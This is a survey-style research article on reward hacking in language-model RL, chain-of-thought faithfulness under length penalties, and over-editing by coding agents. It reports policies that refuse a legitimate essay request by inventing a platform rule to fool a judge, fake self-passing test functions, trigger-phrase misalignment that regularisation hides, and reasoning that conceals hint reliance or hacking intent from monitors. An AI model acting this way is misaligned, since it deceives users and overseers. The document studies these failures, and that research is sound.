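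Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high gold scores, but they had also learned to deceive the gold judge. In one example, a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits, and the policy refused, invented a platform rule against such essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this a 9. The researchers inspected over 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on another benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. These runs had no reference penalty, so they do not show whether one would have prevented the strategy. The results suggest that a gold score is itself a proxy, and that reading the outputs can reveal failures that a second judge misses.

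### A penalty that stopped an exploit and most of the learning

A reference penalty prevented reward hacking in a coding experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems, using a deliberately flawed grader. Each problem included a note that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model wrote its own `run_tests()` and the function ran without an error, even if it was empty, the grader gave the same maximum reward as for a correct program.

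The researchers measured accuracy with the real tests. They counted an output as hacking if it defined a self-passing `run_tests()` and gave a wrong solution. During training, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) described the model as an expert Python programmer. The table gives results with that prompt and with no system prompt.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Hacking, no system prompt |
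|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with reference penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

Without a penalty, the model exploited the reward on about half of the problems, and on 53.6% of them even when the system prompt told it not to. The reference penalty eliminated the exploit, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under all four system prompts.

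The same strength of 0.05 failed in the LLM-judge experiment. One possible reason is that the untrained coding model never used the exploit on the test problems. Writing a fake test function is a distinct, very unlikely action, so adopting it increases divergence a lot at once. A policy can learn to get high scores from a flawed judge through many small changes that are already plausible under the reference policy. The judge experiment also ran for up to 1,200 steps, compared with 200 updates here. Neither paper tests these explanations.

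### Penalising drift only under the default prompt

An ordinary reference penalty applies to the outputs that training is trying to improve, so it resists useful changes as well as harmful ones. Zhao, Wu and colleagues' alternative, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), leaves the outputs under the training prompt alone. It has the policy write additional outputs with no system prompt, and penalises their divergence from what the original model would have written:

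loss = GRPO loss under the training prompt + w · KL(π ‖ π₀) under the default prompt

The same parameters produce outputs under both prompts, so a habit learned under one can appear under the other, as the 41.8% hacking rate without a system prompt shows. PPR penalises this transfer. The researchers think the penalty also makes the policy less likely to try the exploit under the training prompt, which gives GRPO fewer chances to reinforce it.

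This idea comes from a broader hypothesis about personas, the characters a model adopts in different contexts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every system prompt, and that training close to this default makes a new behaviour spread widely. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the further a training prompt moved a model's internal activations from their default state, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

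There is strong evidence that PPR suppresses this exploit. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts at every weight w from 0.01 to 1, but a prompt that explained the loophole and encouraged its use still produced 7.6% hacking at the lowest weight.

The evidence that PPR preserves more accuracy than an ordinary penalty is weaker. Under the training prompt, the difference is 3.5 points, or about five of the 150 test problems, and the ranges across runs overlap. The comparison also uses only one strength for the ordinary penalty. Larger weights reduced accuracy under PPR, so a weaker ordinary penalty might have stopped the exploit with less loss of accuracy.

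PPR can also hide a behaviour instead of removing it. In a separate experiment, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B to write programs that passed only the visible tests. Without PPR, the hacking rate was about 69% under both the training prompt and other prompts. With PPR, it fell to 10.7% under other prompts but rose to 74.2% under the training prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result when trained on risky financial advice accompanied by a code phrase. With PPR, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 61.3% of the time when the phrase was present and 4.6% when it was absent. A developer who measured divergence only under the default prompt would see little wrong with such a model.

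### When staying close preserves a fault

In the coding experiment, the reference policy did not hack, so staying close to it was safe. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied a case in which the reference policy already produced the answers that a flawed verifier accepted. Their policy was a 101,706-parameter network that multiplied two single-digit numbers. With 64 problems and only 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of every answer.

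For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. They measured the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over the problems. Before reinforcement learning, the hack fraction was about 0.13 and accuracy was 0.44.

When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the hack fraction to 0.025. This happened because the problems share parameters. Suppose the verifier accepts "97" for 3 × 4 and rejects it for the other 63 problems. Whenever the model answers "97" to one of those 63, the update makes "97" less likely. Some of this effect carries over to 3 × 4 and counteracts the mistaken reward. To check this explanation, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems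 sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference.

A reference penalty removed this benefit. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value, and accuracy was 0.821 instead of 0.978. The closed-form optimum predicts the unchanged hack fraction, because it preserves the reference policy's probability ratio between any two equally rewarded answers. If 13% of accepted answers remain wrong, a policy that always satisfies the verifier is right only about 87% of the time. The rest of the loss probably comes from answers that the verifier rejects, because the penalty keeps some probability on those too.

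With sampled GRPO and no penalty, the hack fraction fell by 0.10 when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but rose by 0.66 when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. The fall became a rise when a wrong answer worked on about 27% of the problems. At its optimum, a reference penalty would prevent both changes.

A reference penalty therefore helps if training without it would increase the ratio of exploits to honest solutions, and hurts if training without it would reduce that ratio. The fake `run_tests()` function worked on every coding problem and was absent from the original model's test outputs, so both conditions favoured the penalty. A weak test suite for a single task is closer to the isolated wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this difference may explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking and others do not.

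They have not tested this on a full-sized language model, and the results of their small experiment depended on the size of the updates. At the two highest learning rates with the Adam optimiser, training amplified even the isolated wrong answers in all ten runs. The more general conclusion does not depend on their network. A reference penalty guarantees a low hacking rate only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the permitted divergence is small, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also points out.

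### Penalising steepness instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid regions where the reward is unreliable without keeping the policy close to its starting point. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model's parameters causes a large drop. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average training reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and γ is the strength of the penalty.

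With one parameter, the reward at a small distance δ from a peak is roughly its maximum minus hδ²/2, where h measures the peak's sharpness. The squared gradient is h²δ², so at the same distance, a peak ten times sharper has a penalty 100 times as large. Training is noisy and rarely settles exactly at a peak, so the penalty favours broad peaks over narrow ones.

The method applies the penalty by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and calculating the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to reduce the steepness. In one set of experiments, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the outputs.

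The researchers compared the method to a reference penalty on Qwen2.5 models, scoring chat by win rate against reference answers and GSM8K by accuracy.

| Task and training reward | Model | No penalty | Reference penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
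| GSM8K, rule-based reward | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the LLM judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The reference penalty prevented that collapse. With the rule-based reward, which is harder to fool, the same kind of penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by 8 points. Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison.

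The chat comparison is reasonably fair, because the researchers searched for the best strength of each method at each model size. But all of the models are small, and the proof behind the method assumes continuous outputs and a true reward that changes smoothly, whereas text is discrete and changing a single digit can make an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a broad peak can be a wrong one, and that their penalty would then encourage hacking, though they did not see this happen.

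### Moving the reference policy

A developer can also keep the reference penalty and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum, these resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r/β), so the policy after i rounds is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/i with the original reference policy.

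Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often a gold reward model preferred their summaries to the reference summaries. Resetting the reference model raised this win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1B Pythia model and by 8 to 16 points for two others. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already had a win rate of 82.5% without resets and fell to 82.0% with them. For the Pythia model, no fixed penalty strength matched the resets.

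The benefit must therefore come from the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient grew briefly and then shrank. As the gradient shrank, the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. The researchers conclude that resets are an indirect form of gradient regularisation. Resets also need many more training steps, which may account for part of the gain.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

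*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual argument for omitting the reference penalty. Learning to write long chains of thought requires a model's outputs to become very different from the original model's, so penalizing the difference is unnecessary. The system also avoids learned reward models because policies exploit them. It rewards mathematics answers with an exact check, and the developers rewrote the problems so that every answer was an integer.

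Their 32B model reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for their first attempt with ordinary GRPO. However, in the published breakdown they attribute that gain to five other changes, such as discarding groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. The breakdown does not include the effect of removing the reference penalty.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open-weight model families, also leave out the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Leaving it out is easiest to justify when the check is hard to fool, but even a verifiable reward can be fooled, as the LeetCode grader was. Even when large changes are needed, not all of them are necessarily good, so developers depend more on the verifier without the penalty.

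### Stability and long training

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA started with R1-1.5B, which could already write coherent chains of thought, and trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers used a penalty strength of only 0.0001 and reset the reference policy when progress stalled or test scores fell.

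The earlier bound for rewards between 0 and 1 lets the optimal policy diverge by up to 10,000 nats when the penalty strength is 0.0001. This limit excludes almost no policies, so any benefit must come from steadier training. The NVIDIA researchers report that the penalty helped keep the outputs varied.

Even at this strength, they found that the penalty could come to dominate the loss. This may be because they used the K3 estimator, which contains the ratio π₀/π. The ratio becomes very large when the policy samples a token that has a very low probability under the policy but a much higher one under the reference policy. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy brings the ratio back to 1.

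The first stage of training ended with unstable behaviour and falling test scores. After a reset, training resumed with the same settings and the scores improved again. Over the whole run, average accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on code. This is evidence that a small penalty with resets is compatible with long training, but only weak evidence that it caused the gains, because each reset also restarted the optimiser and later stages changed the data, the number of rollouts and the reward. One change added a penalty for outputs that failed to end properly, after the model began repeating its answers without stopping.

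### Keeping earlier skills

Drift can also damage skills that the new training does not cover. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. It finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it trains the model on its own outputs, which favours solutions close to the original policy.

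*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO caused less forgetting and less divergence than supervised fine-tuning, but in its results the two were less closely linked. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and lost performance on other tasks was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and some models diverged further but forgot less.

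These results support staying close to the original model, but they support a reference penalty less clearly. If reinforcement learning already tends towards nearby solutions, an explicit penalty may add little. These comparisons also use KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the divergence that the standard penalty is meant to limit. *RL's Razor* does not establish why divergence and forgetting are linked, or whether the link holds for the largest models. A developer who wants to preserve earlier skills therefore still has to test them directly, with and without the penalty.

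## Tests of what length-penalised models do

Benchmark scores measure whether a shorter answer is still correct, but not whether the model approaches other tasks differently. Two researchers looked for such changes during a two-week research sprint in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 mathematics problems, using a variant of GRPO with Arora and Zanette's correctness-gated penalty, which here counted tokens in both the chain of thought and the answer. They then tested the models on spelling, code, refusals and chat, which were not in the training data.

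The study's most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up during training, but the test used only one attempt at each of 30 problems, so it could have missed a loss of several points.

### Shortcuts on unrelated tasks

In the spelling test, the model had to count the errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelling, "independant". The original Qwen3-4B went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a penalty strength of 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it considered whole paragraphs at a time, which took far fewer tokens, and concluded that there were no errors.

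The model chose this approach at the start of its chain of thought, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word. It could still do the careful check but did so less reliably by default.

The test was small, with one text, one error and about 100 attempts per model. The 10-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so the training on mathematics, rather than the penalty, could have caused part of the drop.

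The coding test has a better control. The model received the code for a class and had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the complete working program. The researchers compared the original Qwen3-4B, a version trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and a version trained with a penalty for 100 steps at strength 0.4 and then 60 more at 0.6. Each version attempted each task 50 times.

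On two tasks, the penalised model's accuracy fell sharply. The model wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped and left out the rest of the class. A second language model that read the chains of thought could not detect the omissions, because the penalised model had not mentioned deciding to leave code out.

In both tasks, the missing methods did not call the extracted method, so they needed no changes. To test whether this mattered, the researchers reordered the class so that at least one later method needed an update. The penalised model's accuracy then recovered completely. They conclude that the model still makes all the essential changes and skips only copying existing code, which they consider a mild form of laziness.

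The reordering test is good evidence that the omissions depended on whether any changes remained to be made. The omissions could still cause harm. Although a user who read the output as a list of changes would lose nothing, the request was for complete code, and a user who replaced the old file with the output would lose working methods.

A length penalty favours this shortcut, but an edit penalty would discourage it because each missing method counts as a large deletion. In the CROCODIL experiments, where the reward favoured small edits, the model instead left requested changes undone.

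### Refusals and ordinary chat

The researchers also gave three models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. The third model was a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen that Arora and Zanette had trained. A language model sorted the replies into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal.

Compared with training without a penalty, training with a length penalty made terse refusals more common in all three models, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the 7B model and 3 for Nemotron-Nano-8B. Explained refusals became less common. The total refusal rate changed little, and not in the same direction for every model, so the penalty mainly changed how the models refused. Fewer explanations are a loss for users with legitimate requests, because an explanation might have shown them how to rephrase.

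The length penalty barely changed Qwen3-4B's answers in ordinary chat. A language model compared answers to 100 real user prompts from versions trained with and without the penalty, checking for confident falsehoods, confusion, a hostile or crude tone, and too little or too much information. The results were very similar for both versions. The judge saw only the answers, so the test did not assess the chains of thought. With 100 prompts, it could also miss a change of a few percentage points in a rare fault.

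### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The main dispute is over faithfulness, or whether the chain of thought states what the answer depended on. Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty reduced faithfulness, but the same penalty has also been found to increase it.

Both used multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. The model answers each question with and without the hint. If it switches to the hinted option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should disclose that. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought does so.

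The studies differed in what they counted as disclosure. The two researchers report that Arora and Zanette searched the chain of thought for words such as "stanford" and "professor". The two researchers used a language model as a judge, which counted a chain of thought as faithful only if the reasoning used the hint as grounds for the answer. A chain of thought that includes the professor's opinion and a statement that the model must reason independently, then ends with the professor's option, would pass the keyword search but be judged unfaithful.

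The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 answers switch, and before training 60 of them mention the hint and 20 of those admit relying on it. After training, 45 mention it and 30 of those admit relying on it. Faithfulness falls from 60% to 45% by the first measure and rises from 20% to 30% by the second.

Something like this seems to have happened in the real models. The researchers retested Arora and Zanette's trained models. When they counted mentions, their results matched the published ones within the margin of error for all but one model. When they counted stated reliance, faithfulness rose with the penalty strength for every type of hint, and it also rose in the two models the researchers had trained themselves. The disagreement therefore comes largely from how faithfulness is defined, not from differences in training.

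Stating reliance on a hint is closer to faithfulness than only mentioning the hint. If a model uses a hint but its reasoning mentions the hint and denies relying on it, the reader gets a false account of the answer. But mentions are useful too, because a person who distrusts a source can look more closely at every answer that mentions it. Fewer mentions would weaken that check, even if more of the remaining ones included an accurate statement of reliance.

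The share of mentions also changed considerably when the researchers moved the hint between the start, middle and end of the prompt. They mostly put it in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

As a second check, each model was shown its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. It was also asked whether it could confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a general tendency to say yes would not count as honesty. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to admit using it. This held when both models judged the same reasoning, written by the original model. The result supports the main finding, although admitting reliance when asked is easier than volunteering it.

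### What shorter outputs explain

Stated reliance rose roughly in proportion to how much the penalty had shortened a model's answers to separate mathematics problems. This may be because some shorter outputs were already more faithful before training, and the penalty only made the model produce more of them.

To test this, the researchers calculated the faithfulness rate of Qwen3-4B's switched answers at each length. They then weighted the original model's rate at each length by how often the trained model's answers had that length. The result is the faithfulness rate to expect if training had changed only the distribution of lengths.

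Suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of short outputs and 30% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 45%. If training raises the share of short outputs to 90% and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 57%. If the observed rate after training is 74%, the change in lengths accounts for 12 points of the 29-point rise and leaves 17 points, or about 59% of the rise, unexplained.

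After controlling for output length, about 59% of the rise in faithfulness remained unexplained for the most heavily penalised checkpoint. Models trained with a stronger penalty were also more faithful than the original at the same output length, so the change in length cannot explain the whole rise. It may not have caused the other 41% either, because length could be correlated with another cause, such as the difficulty of the question.

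The researchers looked for other causes of the rise in faithfulness but found none. The word "wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, became rarer per token as training went on. But among answers of similar length, those with more of these reversals were more often faithful, so the decline in "wait" does not explain the rise. The researchers also searched the model's internal activations for a direction that corresponded to faithfulness, but did not find a reliable one.

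Part of the rise during training could come from reinforcement learning itself. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues as finding that rewarding only correct outcomes improves faithfulness at first. This effect cannot explain the whole rise, because stronger penalties produced larger rises.

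### An experiment with the opposite result

NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias* describes a July 2026 experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reason at several target lengths. The compressed reasoning mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, but the hints still steered the answers at nearly the same rate. With the shortest reasoning, a monitor's detection rate fell more for the 14B model (from 69% to 49%) than for the 4B model (from 60% to 48%).

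To control for length, the researchers deleted random sentences from full-length reasoning until it was as short as the compressed reasoning. The compressed reasoning still mentioned the hints far less often than the randomly shortened reasoning, so training had removed a larger share of the hint mentions than of other text.

The fall in mentions agrees with Arora and Zanette's result and does not contradict a rise in stated reliance. The monitor's lower detection rate is harder to reconcile with the sprint's findings, because a monitor should have detected the hint's influence more easily if more of the reasoning openly relied on it. The two experiments used different forms of length pressure and different questions, so the definition of disclosure may explain only part of the disagreement.

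### Predicting a model from its reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three forms of length pressure on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They used the fixed cut-off from *ThinkPrune*, the prompted token target from L1, and the reward from *Kimi k1.5*, which compares each output's length with the shortest and longest in its group. All training was on competition mathematics. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

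Their measure of faithfulness is broader than disclosure of a hint. A second language model sees a question with the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a related question. It does this with and without the chain of thought. If a is its accuracy, the score is

(a with reasoning − a without reasoning) / (1 − a without reasoning)

For instance, if the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, the score is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. The questions came from seven decision tasks, such as predicting diabetes from a patient's record.

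The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, but large reductions in length did not always lower it:

| Model and length pressure | Reduction in reasoning length | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative reward | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group-relative reward | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |

The main cause was that the models answered less consistently. If a model gives its usual answer only 80% of the time, no predictor can be right more often than that, however good the explanation. In the example above, this would cap the score at 50%. Across the 15 cases, changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and only 0.46 with changes in length.

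On the diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and almost nobody else, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. With L1 and a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients, and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably matched that reasoning. The faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

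Such inconsistency is a serious fault, especially in a medical decision, but it differs from hiding a reason. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting models, so some of the inconsistency could come from training on mathematics rather than from the length pressure. On other tasks, the training made answers more consistent. With L1 on Qwen3-4B, consistency in predicting the results of a bank's marketing rose from 74.7% to at least 83%, and the faithfulness score rose by about 20 points.

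### What a monitor can still detect

The same team also planted influences in the prompt and tested whether a monitor could detect them from the chain of thought alone. The monitor's score ranged from 0 to 1 and was high only if it flagged influenced answers and not the others.

When the influence was the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still typically began with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it. A model can acknowledge this kind of influence in one sentence, so the acknowledgement can still fit when reasoning is kept short.

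The result was different on medical questions, where the planted sentence described a wrong option as what most colleagues believed or what doctors most often diagnosed. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 with the 512-token target. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The three L1 settings differ only in the target in the prompt, so the extra loss at 512 tokens comes from asking the trained model for shorter reasoning, not from additional training.

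The loss in score was more closely related to how much the model's outputs had shortened than to their final length. Olmo3-7B trained with the 512-token target wrote more tokens than Qwen3-8B trained with the fixed cut-off, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83. A minimum token count would therefore be a poor safeguard across different models.

The monitor failed for two reasons that match the dispute over definitions. In Qwen3-8B with the 512-token target, the planted claim often disappeared from the reasoning. The monitor classified the claim as ignored in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% for the original model. In Qwen3-4B, the claim often remained but appeared only as confirmation of a clinical argument, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count these cases as disclosure, but a judge that requires stated reliance might not,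 because the reasoning no longer presents the claim as the reason for the answer.

Heavy length pressure can therefore make models state their reliance on a hint less often, at least with some hints. The sprint researchers may not have compressed the reasoning enough to see this drop. They suspected that the trend would reverse with more compression, but they struggled to shorten the reasoning further without damaging the model's abilities. None of these experiments used a model larger than 14B, so they are weak evidence of how frontier models would behave.

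### Readable reasoning with the work left out

A short chain of thought can be easy to read but contain few of the model's calculations. Arora and Zanette give an example in which someone converts half of $300 into pounds and half into euros, and the model must find the difference between the two amounts. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the chain of thought contains both conversions and the subtraction. At 0.4, it is a three-step plan with no numbers, and the calculations appear only in the answer. A user who reads the whole output can still check them, but a monitor that reads only the chain of thought cannot.

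Other evidence on length penalties is mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that penalising reasoning above a fixed length would make models harder to monitor, and confirmed this in toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalising the number of words, but their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because a program that separates words at spaces would count very few in Chinese text. The models could therefore lower their word count without reasoning less, but people who did not know Chinese could no longer read the reasoning.

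Penalising the content of reasoning carries a more direct risk. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reward hacking in the chain of thought, and the models learned to hide their intentions while continuing to hack. The penalty depended on what the reasoning contained rather than its length, so concealing the hacking could reduce the penalty however much the models wrote.

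## What patch size measures in working coding agents

In the bug-repair experiments, researchers knew the smallest correct repair, so extra size was a reasonable sign of over-editing. Coding agents work on whole repositories, where extra size may also come from tests, documentation or a different but equally good solution. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) studied 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that the median system's successful patches contained 122% more changes than the developers' own. Asking for a minimal patch barely reduced the excess, although the same request had worked well on single functions.

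### Removing each block and rerunning the tests

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested whether the extra changes were needed. They took 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent with 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests failed without it.

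Suppose `parse_date("")` should return `None` but raises an error. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The test fails only if the fix is removed, so a quarter of the blocks are needed.

On SWE-bench Verified, which supplied 6,728 of the runs, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. This ratio includes the agent's tests but not the developer's, because the benchmark stores the developer's tests separately from the fix. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone.

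The researchers defined extra edits as changes to tests plus all blocks that the task didn't need. Tests made up 61% of these edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%.

Many of the added tests were useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. For about 5% of the bugs, an agent's new or strengthened test caught a bug that the benchmark's tests missed. A maintainer might still not want every test, but deleting them all would make later mistakes harder to detect.

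### Comparing agents' code with developers'

On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three, all of them versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

About 11% of an agent's code blocks were therefore unneeded, but a reviewer can't safely skip them, because most still affected what the code did. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small programs to compare the code's behaviour with and without each of these blocks, and removing the block changed the behaviour in 89% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 also checked a sample and found changes in 81%, compared with GPT-6.1 Sol's 89%.

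For 35.5% of the blocks checked this way, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block did something useful that the tests didn't cover. For 44.6%, it behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed something that the developer left alone.

Goel and colleagues used these comparisons to define two further checks, and the ranking of agents and developers depends on which one is used:

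| A code block counts as needed if removing it | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's version has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The comparison reverses in the middle row, where 12 models do worse than developers and none does better. That check is stricter on agents, though. A developer's patch always matches itself, so any block that affects behaviour counts as needed, while an agent's block has to match the developer's choice. The last row removes this advantage but also gives agents credit for changes that nobody requested. The safest reading is that agents and developers leave similar amounts of code that the tests don't require, and that agents add more behaviour that the developer didn't choose.

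The results also differ on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Most of these tasks add a feature, and the patches have about six times as many blocks. Code makes up 58% of the extra edits, and tests only 26%. The share of code blocks that are needed is about the same for agents (79.7%) and developers (78.5%). Models that solve more DeepSWE tasks tend to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59), whereas on SWE-bench Verified the two are unrelated. The behaviour comparisons were not run on DeepSWE, so some of the fifth of code blocks counted as unneeded is probably useful in ways the tests miss.

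### Size as a sign of unneeded code

A size penalty could still work as a simple approximation if large blocks were usually the unneeded ones. Goel and colleagues tested this by treating a block as a rough sign of over-editing if it lay outside every function that the developer changed. In pairs with one block outside those functions and one inside, the removal test identifies the outside block 71.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Picking the larger block is right only 47.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

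The removal test is far from perfect, since only 43% of the blocks it flags lie outside those functions. The marker is also imperfect, because good code can go in places the developer didn't touch. The researchers prepared a study with human reviewers but have not run it.

Similarly, the size of a whole patch can't by itself show whether an agent made repeated attempts at repair or the task needed more code. In *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026), seven agents added features to a framework for numerical computing, and for six of them the failed patches were larger than the successful ones. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the median failed patch changed 758 lines and the median successful one 485. That agent also made 13 separate edits in a typical failed run and five in a successful one, which suggests repeated attempts at repair. Qwen3-Coder's failed patches were larger by a similar proportion, but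 it made about as many edits in failed runs as in successful ones, so the tasks it failed may have needed more code.

### What this implies for an edit penalty

Goel and colleagues did not train a model with an edit penalty, so the consequences for training described here are inferred from their measurements. On tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, a penalty on total patch size would fall largely on tests and documentation. The benchmark resets test files before grading, so an agent that stopped writing tests would earn the same task reward and a smaller penalty. Excluding test files from the count would easily correct this, but the penalty would still be larger for a long necessary change than for a short needless one.

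A penalty on unneeded blocks would be closer to what developers want, but it would require many extra test runs because each block needs its own. An average patch has 4.5 blocks on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE, so a group of 16 successful rollouts would need about 72 extra runs per SWE-bench task and 450 per DeepSWE task. Checking only code would roughly halve the SWE-bench figure.

Such a penalty would also be open to reward hacking. A patch with a single code block always counts as fully necessary, because the task fails without it. The method also merges blocks separated by only one unchanged line, so a policy could raise its score by rewriting the lines between two edits to join them into one block, even though the patch would be larger. It could also learn to omit useful behaviour that the tests don't cover.

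An experiment on finished patches shows how serious that last problem could be. The researchers removed code blocks from 2,495 patches whenever the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still passed. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed under the stricter check, and 10.9% of the patches no longer solved the task. The researchers also asked models to justify each part of a patch and drop any part they couldn't justify. Of the blocks dropped this way, 65.7% were unneeded, and only 1.8% of the patches broke, but the models found just over a third of the unneeded code.

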